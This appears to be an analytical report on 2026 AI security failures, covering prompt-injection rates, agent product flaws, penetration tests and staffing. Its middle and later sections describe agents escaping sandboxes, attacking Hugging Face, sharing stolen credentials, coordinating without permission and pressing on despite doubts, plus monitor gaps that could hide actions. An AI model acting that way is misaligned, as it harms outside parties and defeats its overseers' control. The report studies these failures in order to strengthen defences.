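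These results improved quickly. Without safeguards, attacks on the previous model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 31.5 per cent of browsing attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an attacker with 200 attempts could break Opus 4.6 in 57.1 per cent of cases when it operated a computer, even with safeguards. Developers have clearly put skilled people on this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes a model trained to attack other models so that the company can find weaknesses before release.

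Customers have trouble comparing products because developers don't publish the same breakdown of rates. In June 2026, VentureBeat singled out Anthropic for reporting rates separately for each kind of use.

### Is prompt injection "largely solved"?

Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that "we have largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice", and posted Gray Swan's results as evidence. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes his argument that a well-trained model, probes and auto mode together bring attackers' success rate down to "~0". Anthropic adds that its tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

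Evidence from outside the company supports this. Willison (2026) describes a test agent, running on Opus 4.6, that people tried to trick by email into revealing a secret. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. He thinks the developers' training seems to make these attacks much harder.

Alderson objects that this falls short of his standard, which is that the fix for a known flaw has to work every time. He compares it to a class of attack on AES, a widely used encryption method. These attacks took hundreds of millions of measurements to recover a key, but manufacturers still changed their hardware and software to stop them. He would accept "largely solved" if there were a clear path to a zero rate, or a zero rate in certain predictable circumstances.

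Part of Alderson's case is too harsh, because the 2 per cent figure is for the model without its extra safeguards, and Cherny's claim was about all the layers together. Anthropic's browsing test found no vulnerable scenarios among 129, but that doesn't establish the zero rate Alderson asks for, because a test can miss rare failures. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of the situations customers meet, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Anthropic instead chose them for high-quality attacks, which makes the result more impressive against known kinds of attack but doesn't show what an attacker with a new idea could do.

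*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of auto mode in its coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00 per cent. Within weeks, Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, tried his own attack and succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time. His sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but one reliable attack is enough to show that the rate isn't zero.

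Rehberger's attack never asked the model to do anything harmful. An attack that looks ordinary throughout can get past both of Anthropic's layers, the probes that check inputs and the classifier that checks outputs. That is a common-cause failure, although Anthropic argues that the layers fail independently because they check different things.

Large numbers of attempts don't guarantee a wide range of attacks either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of the same small model, each against attacks from a different automated tool. One tool had produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The copy trained on the larger collection was less well defended. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers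 think that the tools kept rewording a few tricks. A specialist can help by sorting attacks by how they work and looking for missing kinds.

OpenAI has been more cautious than Cherny. In December 2025 it admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Another option is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft design that tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to stop indirect injections. FIDES comes closer to Alderson's standard because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but such rules will also block some legitimate work.

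"Largely solved" reasonably describes the attacks in Anthropic's tests of its best-protected products. But it is a poor guide for a customer deciding whether to give an agent access to payroll, who needs to know how much damage the first successful attack would do.

### Flaws in Claude Code, Copilot and Grok

Many flaws in agent products have little to do with whether a model recognises hostile text. Claude Code, for example, had two flaws at the same point in its operation. The trust-dialog flaw let a project's code run too early, and the US government's vulnerability database rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. The second flaw, rated 7.5, could send out data, including the customer's Anthropic access keys.

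Ordinary review had a good chance of catching both flaws, because reviewers routinely ask what a program does before the user says yes. Anthropic fixed the first in version 1.0.111 and the second in version 2.0.65. Rashidi doesn't say how long each fix took. An experienced team normally searches the surrounding code for similar flaws after finding one. Anthropic may have done so and missed the second, but the sequence suggests that the first search was not thorough enough.

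A flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity, allowed command injection, in which a program treats outside input as a command. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Visual Studio version 17.14.12. Command injection is much older than language models, and reviewers and automatic tools look for it, but it is harder to spot in an agent because the input may pass through a model before it reaches the command.

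The third case suggests how long repairs can take. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm Adversa found a way to make xAI's assistant, Grok, leak users' chats and other personal information. xAI learned of it in June 2026, and Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared on 20 August, at least seven weeks later. A reviewer might not have foreseen this particular deception, but in a normal review they would have asked whether an assistant that holds private chats needs to be able to send data to an address chosen by a stranger.

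Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome.

### What the penetration tests found

Most published research examines open-source agents, partly because anyone can inspect them. Commercial agents might be safer, since companies usually have stricter coding standards and formal reviews. Eykholt and colleagues tested this in 2025 by attacking two proprietary agent products with permission, and published the results in 2026.

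The first product helped programmers find and repair bugs. An outsider whose only access was submitting a bug report could influence the repairs the agent proposed and run code on the servers behind the product. From those servers, the testers reached storage that held copies of other customers' code.

The second product let customers design their own agents. It ran their code in a container with no limits on outbound traffic and little filtering of system calls. The container also held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some data remained in storage between sessions, which could have let one customer see another's files.

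Eykholt and colleagues then asked the development teams which protections they had been relying on. The first team thought that a user who asked the agent to look at a bug report had consented to everything the agent did next. But the testers could hide instructions from the user in a report that the agent would still read. The team had also listed permitted commands, choosing them mostly from those the agent used in benchmark tests. A command's usefulness in those tests didn't make it safe, and some of the permitted commands could start other programs.

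The team's third assumption was that the company's cloud systems would be safe for an agent because they had safely hosted ordinary applications. A competent security department could easily make the same mistake. The company's monitoring didn't flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. Someone had to realise that an agent acting on a stranger's text should no longer be treated as a trusted internal service.

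Eykholt and colleagues conclude that the complex attack surfaces of agents "have surpassed the expertise of typical developers and users alike". They recommend ready-made, hardened sandboxes that non-expert developers can add.

Their evidence supports a narrower claim. Two products are a small sample, the tests are from 2025, and the researchers don't identify either product as coming from a frontier developer. They also acknowledge that many weaknesses in agents belong to familiar classes. Cloud security specialists normally check for open outbound traffic, forgotten certificates and storage that outlives a session. As with the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the builders hadn't used established techniques. Ready-made sandboxes would help with that, but they wouldn't protect a customer who connects the sandboxed agent to every account the company has.

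### What product flaws say about staffing

Companies with very large security operations also ship flaws like these, so each flaw is not necessarily evidence that the developer has too few specialists. Cross describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, that could leak data without the user doing anything. SC Media reports another attack on the assistant in August 2026, in which it gave away a password.

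Counting published flaws can make a less careful company look better. A company that pays researchers to look for flaws and publishes what they find will have a longer list than one that does neither. Popular products also attract more researchers.

The kind of flaw is more informative. A new way to deceive a model reveals little about staffing, because it may be that nobody knew to look for it. A container with unrestricted outbound traffic suggests that no specialist reviewed the design, or that somebody overruled the reviewer. Repeated flaws in the same part of a product suggest that the team fixes individual bugs without looking for their common cause.

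Slow fixes can also be a warning sign. At the Berlin hacking contest in 2026, several attempts on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex used flaws that other people had already reported to the vendors but that were still present in the contest versions. A week's delay would be normal, but several months would suggest a backlog. The security team may have too few people to write fixes, or it may have written them and be waiting for a product team to release them.

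## Is the cause too few specialists, or too little priority and authority for them?

Nothing published shows that frontier developers tried and failed to hire enough security specialists. At OpenAI, the evidence points more towards unclear rules about who should stop a run, and at Anthropic, towards a part of the business that its specialists didn't cover. Both companies also grew quickly and had models that looked for ways around their limits, which would have made security harder for any team.

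### What the workforce surveys measure

The usual evidence of a shortage comes from ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies security professionals. According to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*, ISC2 estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worked in security worldwide and that employers needed another 4.8 million.

The second number is less reliable than it looks. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that the gap was the number of professionals participants said their organisations needed, minus the number at work. A manager who has six staff and wants ten adds four to the gap, even if the company has funded only six posts and filled them all. The measure therefore includes both posts employers can't fill and posts they won't pay for, and people who work in security have reasons to want bigger teams.

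ISC2 (2025) left its estimate of the workforce gap out of its latest study, a survey of 16,029 professionals, because participants in the previous two studies had called critical skills a greater need than extra people. In the new study, 59 per cent reported critical or significant skills shortages in their teams, according to MeriTalk's *ISC2 Report Cyber Experts Say They Need Skills More Than Headcount*. In a 2026 SANS Institute survey of almost 1,000 people, skills gaps overtook staff shortages for the first time in the survey's three years.

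These results also deserve some caution. SANS sells security training and ISC2 sells certificates, so both benefit more from findings of a skills shortage than from findings of a budget shortage. Some of the questions also do little to distinguish good teams from bad ones. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* (2025) reports that 95 per cent of respondents had at least one skills gap, which would probably be true of most good teams too.

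The same ISC2 study found that 36 per cent of respondents reported budget cuts and 24 per cent reported layoffs. Some experienced people were therefore looking for work during the supposed shortage. Employers with money could probably hire more easily than a gap of 4.8 million workers suggests.

### The rarer combination of skills

Securing an agent can require knowing how to isolate it, how attackers exploit flaws, and how trained models behave. The surveys don't show how many people know all three. ISC2's *Aligning Skills People and Hiring in Cybersecurity* (2026) lists AI, cloud computing and application security among the skills that teams need, but "AI" there could mean either using a chatbot to sort alerts or containing an agent.

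Whether developers could hire enough of these specialists depends on how many exist. Suppose one in 1,000 of the world's 5.5 million security workers had the full combination, or 5,500 people. Five developers that each wanted 100 of them would need to recruit one in eleven. That would be difficult, since governments and cloud providers want them too, but possible for rich employers. If only one in 50,000 had it, there would be 110 in the world, and the developers would be at least 390 short however much they paid.

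*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) is the closest thing to expert testimony on this question, drawing on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It argues that older security practice alone can't fully deal with the threats from frontier AI, which supports the idea that the necessary skills are new. It also notes that cost and limited organisational capacity can delay known fixes. None of the ten areas that the experts ranked most important is about training or recruiting specialists, although the most cost-effective proposal was a shared hub of tools, guidance and teaching materials. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and whose misconfigured environment was involved in Anthropic's incidents. RAND reviewed the paper and told its reviewers about this and other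 conflicts of interest.

One objection to the shortage explanation is that frontier developers can outbid most employers. Alderson assumes they can hire the people they need, but gives no figures on pay or recruitment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the company had been staffing up, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

A developer also doesn't need to find all the skills in one person, because a kernel specialist, a penetration tester and a machine-learning researcher can review a sandbox together. That is harder when an alert arrives at night and one responder has to decide what it means. A shortage of people with all these skills could help explain why OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue in June 2026, but it is a weak explanation for a design that the company had months to review.

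Avoiding some of the known design errors didn't require rare skills. Alderson describes another OpenAI sandbox whose builders blocked one type of web request and apparently assumed this would stop agents from writing to the internet. They also allowed connections to a cloud provider's entire storage service, which many unrelated customers use. He claims that every security professional he knows would have rejected the design. He is judging it with hindsight, and OpenAI hasn't explained its choices, but an ordinary network security engineer could easily recognise both mistakes.

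### Lowering a failure rate or closing a flaw

Alderson's alternative explanation is that the developers approach security with the habits of model training. He uses SQL injection as an example of a flaw that needs a complete fix. In this old attack, a website treats a visitor's text as a command to its database. The standard fix keeps text and commands separate, so the website never runs the text as a command. A filter that recognised 99.99 per cent of malicious entries would still leave the website vulnerable.

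Improving such a filter helps less than one might expect. Suppose that an attacker makes 50,000 different attempts and the filter misses each with a probability of 1 in 10,000:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A filter that is ten times better reduces the attacker's chance of at least one success from 99.3 per cent to about 39 per cent. The attacker can restore the original odds by making ten times as many attempts. If a repair removes the flaw, the number of attempts makes no difference.

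People who train models can rarely remove a flaw in this sense. Instead, they reduce the rate of bad answers from one version to the next, which is a real achievement for most purposes.

Alderson accepts that his standard doesn't extend to whole systems. Nobody can repair a flaw that nobody has found, so a company has to rely on noticing trouble and responding to it, and neither is certain to work. A developer therefore needs people who can both apply Alderson's standard and reason about probabilities, and who know which approach a problem requires.

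Alderson also describes how false alarms wear responders down. Suppose a monitor checks a million runs, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 99 of those and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the rest. Responders then receive about 1,100 alerts, of which 9 per cent are real. Someone who dismissed every alert would be right about ten times out of eleven but would dismiss all 99 real ones. Conscientious staff can therefore make a bad decision if stopping a run is expensive and they have to justify it each time.

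### Does anyone listen?

Alderson thinks the important question is whether anyone listens when security people say that a run should stop. OpenAI partly concedes this point in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it accepts that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the existing rules were unclear.

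Insiders have made stronger claims. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* relays a press report based on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. Some of them said that after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, OpenAI was warned that its training methods could lead to a hacking incident. Reuters uncovered staff concerns dating back to before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

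OpenAI has also read its own safety rules narrowly. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a February dispute in which critics claimed that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one had not been shown to do. That reading may have been correct, but the models involved in July reportedly worked independently for days, so that condition was less reassuring by the summer.

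Other evidence about OpenAI's culture is disputed or only partly relevant. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In the autumn, the company fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The three believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

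None of the three was a security specialist, and OpenAI fired them months after the break-in, so the dispute can't explain what happened in June and July. But it may affect what happens next time. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argues that staff will be afraid to raise concerns if they can't tell what is allowed.

OpenAI's security team had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That is a lot of authority over people suspected of leaking secrets, which complicates the idea that the security department was weak. But it is unclear from the published accounts whether the team had as much authority over an experiment that a research group wanted to finish.

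The best reply to the authority argument is that OpenAI's own responders advised against stopping in June. Jake Williams called the break-ins negligent both before and after OpenAI published its report. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), he argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting the package server and still failed to add monitoring that would catch the next attempt. If he is right, giving the security team more authority would not have been enough, because the team would have made the same decision.

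Anthropic's experience also suggests that a lack of authority isn't the full explanation. In spring 2026, its security team's company-wide effort took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved some researchers out of model training and paused most new product features. Few security departments have that much authority, but nobody applied it to evaluations on other companies' machines, where the incidents happened.

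### Firms that run untrusted code as a business

Cloud providers and malware laboratories have dealt with hostile programs for much longer than AI developers have. Amazon built Firecracker, one of the microVM engines in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison, to run customers' code on shared machines. A malware laboratory opens files because it suspects they are harmful. Customers of both businesses pay partly for containment, so a breakout is a failure of the product.

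The firms' internal approval rules are mostly private, but their incentives differ from an AI developer's, and this affects who can say no. A cloud provider's security staff design isolation against strangers, and no colleague's project depends on making an exception for one of them. An analyst who disconnects a virus sample loses an afternoon's work. At an AI developer, the person who wants an exception, or wants a run to continue, is a colleague with a deadline, and stopping can be very expensive. OpenAI says its security pause in August came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

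A cloud provider's task is also easier in one respect, because it can usually refuse customers internet access or administrator rights they haven't paid for without harming its product. An AI developer wants its agents to get better at using computers, so it trains them on difficult tasks.

IANS, a research firm that advises corporate security teams, asked its panel of practitioners what companies that use agents should learn from the break-in. The panel's advice gives some idea of what experienced teams elsewhere consider normal practice.

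| Decision | Advice from IANS | OpenAI up to July 2026 | OpenAI's plan since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| When odd behaviour becomes an incident | Thresholds set in advance, for example for scanning or unauthorised use of credentials | A general response plan without a specific procedure for misaligned agents | Triggers based on severity |
| Who halts a run | Predefined actions isolate the agent | On-call staff gave advice, and the company hasn't named who decided | Responders may end an experiment, and should pause it if doubt remains after 30 minutes |
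| When it may restart | After an investigation | Two days after responders found the compromised server, and the company hasn't named who approved it | Rules on who approves a restart |
| How to test the controls | Attacks by persistent agents that reuse what they learn | OpenAI tested the sandbox but missed unknown flaws in the package server | Continuous simulated attacks by OpenAI's own models |

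The most important difference is in the second row. With a threshold set in advance, the agent stops without anyone having to argue for it first, and people can debate the decision afterwards, when a mistake does less harm. The speed of attacks makes this more urgent. Jeff Brown, one of the IANS practitioners, counted less than 13 hours between the first compromised Hugging Face machine and administrator access across several clusters, so a committee that met the next morning would have been too late.

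The advice has drawbacks for a research company. Security evaluations deliberately involve scanning and stolen passwords, so a threshold that works at a bank would stop many legitimate tests. Each evaluation needs its own threshold, based on what its agents have permission to do, and writing one takes skill and time from both researchers and security staff.

### Could any fixed team have kept up?

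Anthropic said that by spring 2026 its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and concluded that its security had to scale with its systems "rather than operate at a fixed capacity". On this view, the main problem was that a team large enough in January was too small by June, not the labour market or the culture.

A simple calculation supports this for manual work. Suppose a team can check every new system, and the number of new systems doubles every six months. After 18 months there are eight times as many, so the same team can check only one in eight. Doubling the team raises this to one in four. If the team instead automates 90 per cent of the checks, the remaining work is 10 per cent of eight, or 0.8 times the original load, and the original team can still do all of it.

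So a team of fixed size could keep up, but only by changing how it worked before the growth overtook it. Some of Anthropic's measures follow this logic. It retired old configurations, made its internal services verify each other's identity, and used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. The calculation understates the team's remaining work, though, because the 10 per cent of checks that still need a person will tend to be the hardest.

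During the month-long freeze in spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the training environments already in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks and misconfigurations. That share is a rough measure of how far checking had fallen behind. The freeze gave the environments' owners time to repair them.

That example also weakens pace as an independent explanation, because Anthropic was able to stop. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after it noticed the model learning to cheat. Competition makes slowing down harder, and the insiders in OODA Loop's account described OpenAI's training methods as increasingly aggressive because of its race with Anthropic. But a developer still chooses how many new systems to build before its reviewers have caught up with the old ones, and that choice reflects its priorities.

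Nor does growth excuse the open connection in Irregular's environment, since software can test a thousand runs for one as easily as ten.

### The models' own behaviour

The last explanation is that the developers lost control because their models were trying to get out. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. In its own post, the company says four patterns of misaligned behaviour contributed: its agents cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

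The agents' written reasoning makes this explanation hard to dismiss. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but carried on to get the solution. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

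But some agents found the same message board, recognised what the others were doing and refused to take part, even though they could have used the same hole in the sandbox. Their refusal is some of the best evidence that a model's inclinations affect whether a weakness leads to a break-in.

Anthropic has tested one possible cause, faulty training tasks. It trained a model on 80 real environments that had let models cheat in training or were found on review to allow it. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports the idea that faulty training tasks can produce reckless agents, although another model simulated every tool the agent used, so no real sandbox was at risk.

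Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and the security expert Alan Woodward have disputed the diagnosis. According to a LessWrong post, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, both said that the model had done what people asked of it, which would put the fault in the instructions. The post argues against this, partly because Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent in internal tests left notes on how others could free themselves from constraints. The agents' doubts about whether the attack was authorised are also evidence against their view.

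#### What the outside investigators could examine

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Ajeya Cotra of METR later called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she argues that a developer can strengthen a sandbox, but in six months more capable agents with the same motives will be searching it for holes.

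This is a good argument against relying on security alone, but it isn't evidence that security contributed less than alignment in July, because the investigators did not examine the two equally. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Alderson adds that the terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Until their third visit, the investigators had data on only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read it.

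Cotra's argument also applies in reverse. A developer that improves its training will still produce some models that misjudge a situation, and somebody has to contain them. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a post about testing methods, considers the behaviour misaligned but the lesson about containment "just as big". Misalignment also can't explain why people who had seen the agents misbehave let them continue.

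#### The under-1 per cent figure

OpenAI's reported results for its product safeguards are relevant to both explanations. OpenAI compared Codex's harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and system prompt with the light, generic instructions it uses for research models. In preliminary experiments, the product version could reduce compromises of infrastructure outside the task to less than 1 per cent of the baseline.

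The figure is a percentage of the attack rate with the generic instructions, not of all runs. If, hypothetically, agents attacked outside systems in 40 of every 100 runs with those instructions, less than 1 per cent of that rate would be fewer than one run in 250. OpenAI reported the result itself and said the safeguards "can" achieve it, which may mean it is the best case.

The same model behaved very differently with different instructions and software, both of which OpenAI already had. This is evidence against the view that the models were bound to attack. OpenAI had to switch off the classifiers to measure the model's full ability, but it could still have told the model to stay within the task. An agent can follow that instruction and still write a working exploit for its assigned target. Anthropic now wants every evaluation prompt to set such limits through instructions, such as "You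 should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment, which may be false, as they were in Irregular's tests.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, another LessWrong post, objects to OpenAI's description of these measures as reducing misalignment, because they suppress the symptoms while the model keeps the tendencies it learned in training. The size of the July attack gives a security reason for the same worry. About 700 agents took part, and 1 per cent of that is seven. A single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and then shared them with the rest. Seven agents might never have formed a group that could use them, but a security team would not want to depend on that.

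### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The four explanations predict different things, and most of the records that would test them are inside the companies.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people to hire | Security posts that stay open for many months despite very high pay | Posts that fill quickly, or good candidates whom the company turned away for lack of budget |
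| Too little authority | A written objection that managers overruled, or a refused request to halt a run | Reviews in which specialists approved the design without reservations |
| Growth that outpaced security | Failures mainly in new systems, with review queues that lengthened as the company expanded | Failures mainly in old systems that reviewers had plenty of time to inspect |
| Misaligned models | Far fewer escape attempts from a differently trained model in the same sandbox | Similar numbers of attempts however the company trained the model |

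Only the last row can be tested with a clean experiment. METR has asked for the access this would require, including permission for outside investigators to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The experiment would reveal a lot about why agents misbehave, but not whether a specialist had objected to the package server.

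Broader access for outside evaluators might show whether the cause is a shortage of specialists or their lack of priority and authority. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, with exceptions for secrets such as model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, although METR says OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish.

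In OpenAI's case, the messages its responders exchanged on 27 June would be more useful than another workforce survey. They might show how many other alerts were waiting, whether the responders asked anyone who understood the agents, and whether they believed they were allowed to stop the run.

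## Can reassigned staff, contractors and AI tools make up a shortfall?

Outside firms, AI tools and engineers borrowed from other teams can do much of the security work, and both Anthropic and OpenAI relied on all three in 2026. Several of the resulting failures were gaps in coverage. Anthropic's company-wide hardening effort left out evaluations, its AI search for break-ins left out a batch of transcripts, and OpenAI's monitoring left out part of its agents' activity. Someone who knows where the agents run still has to decide what the substitutes should work on.

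### Engineers on loan

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide hardening effort, to which it temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers and some researchers. Most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work by early summer. Anthropic described the reassignment in a post about its July incidents, but the effort began before them.

Anthropic hasn't published how long the engineers stayed. If they averaged ten weeks, the company gained 1,500 weeks of work, about as much as 33 people do in a year. Recruiting 33 people could easily have taken longer than the whole effort.

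Anthropic lists six results. The table shows one way the work behind each could be divided between general engineers and specialists. This division is a judgement, because Anthropic doesn't report who did what.

| Result | Work a general engineer can do | Question for a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data | Find out which accounts a service really uses and remove the rest | Whether someone could combine the remaining accounts to reach the same data |
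| Computing clusters that block outbound traffic by default | List the destinations each job needs | Whether a permitted destination leads somewhere else |
| Internal services that verify each other's identity | Add the check to each service | Who issues the identities, and what a stolen one would open |
| Retirement of old configurations and shared services | Move users to the replacements | Which old system is the most dangerous to leave running |
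| Tighter isolation of workloads | Repair the programs that the new limits break | Which limits would hold against a determined agent |
| Closer monitoring of individual machines | Install the sensors | Which behaviour should raise an alert |

The middle column contains most of the hours. General engineers have an advantage in that work, because the person who wrote a service already knows why it has access to a database, while a security specialist would have to find out.

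Suppose 300 services need identity checks. Each takes an engineer three days to change and a specialist half a day to review, for a total of 900 days of changes and 150 days of review. Five specialists doing all the work would need 210 working days, about ten months. With 30 borrowed engineers making the changes, the specialists would only have to review them, and the job would take about 30 working days. Another 30 engineers would barely help, because the five specialists would still need 30 days for the reviews.

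Borrowed engineers are less useful for noticing that a plan omits a whole category of systems. No one noticed the open connection in Irregular's test environment throughout the hardening effort, which Anthropic admits missed evaluations. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that each team had criteria to meet for its own systems, and no team was responsible for a test environment on another company's machines.

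Someone also has to be responsible for the new controls after the engineers return to their products, because a team that meets its criteria can stop meeting them within six months.

OpenAI redirected staff to security, safety and alignment after July, but hasn't said how many or for how long. Its president said the company was hiring. Neither its August repair plan nor Anthropic's post of 31 August sets a target for recruiting security specialists.

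### What outside specialists can take over

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike early in its response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI (2026) said in a 29 July update that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, were helping it check its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's. According to the later technical report, the advisers also helped identify changes to technology, policies and procedures.

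Buying this service is sensible, because few companies can keep a large team of forensic investigators busy all year, and an outside firm sees many more break-ins than any one company's staff. But the advisers joined after the most important decisions had been made. A contractor reading the alert of 27 June would have needed to know what the agents had permission to do and to have the authority to stop a research team's run. A developer can give a contractor that knowledge and authority, but it has to do so before the alert arrives.

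Outside specialists are also good at finding problems that insiders have stopped noticing. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, to which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the agent traffic from models at least as powerful as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

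OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, so coverage has probably improved. It says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Two outside reviewers found these problems in three weeks, which suggests that a little outside expertise can be very useful when reviewers have access to the real system.

A longer collaboration in 2025 had similar benefits. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute probed the company's prototype systems, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. The two teams met roughly weekly from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. Their work covered products but not the research sandboxes that failed a year later.

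OpenAI has also paid for outside research. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company's grant programme had funded 28 projects from more than 1,000 applications by March 2025, and names agent security as one priority for new grants. Such grants add to the field's knowledge, but grant holders don't respond to a developer's security alerts.

#### Evaluations on other people's machines

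Frontier developers also outsource some of their most dangerous tests. Irregular and the UK institute tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models, too, reached the public internet during tests at both evaluators. An evaluator with several clients can afford specialists that no single client would hire for the purpose, but its mistakes can affect all of its clients.

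Expertise at the evaluator doesn't remove the risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes guidance on sandboxing, and it had deliberately turned on internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (23 October 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

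Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Evaluators must seal and check the sandbox, and give a monitor the exact scope of the exercise. The monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and should alert a person and end the exercise if a run goes out of scope. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally and is writing a companion set for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

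The rules correct the assumption that the other company has checked, but Anthropic's post doesn't describe how it will confirm that partners comply. A signed commitment would not have revealed Irregular's open connection. Somebody at Anthropic has to read the partner's network settings, or at least the results of a test from inside the sandbox, and know whether the settings are adequate. A developer that outsources the test therefore needs fewer specialists, but it still needs some.

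#### Buying the sandbox

The IBM researchers who broke into two commercial agent products recommended ready-made, hardened sandboxes for developers without security training. Nvidia offered something similar in late September, an open-source platform with layers of controls meant to stop agents from breaking out, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

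A good shared sandbox lets many companies use the work of a few specialists, and a small developer would probably get better isolation from one than from its own first attempt. But the buyer still has to install updates and decide what the sandbox may contact. The package server at the centre of the Hugging Face break-in was a bought product. OpenAI hosted it inside its research environment, and OpenAI's staff had to judge what would happen if the server had a flaw.

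### OpenAI's repair plan

Much of the plan OpenAI published in August replaces repeated human attention with fixed defaults or software. High-risk agents must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. They must not have any direct or indirect route to the live internet, although some can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

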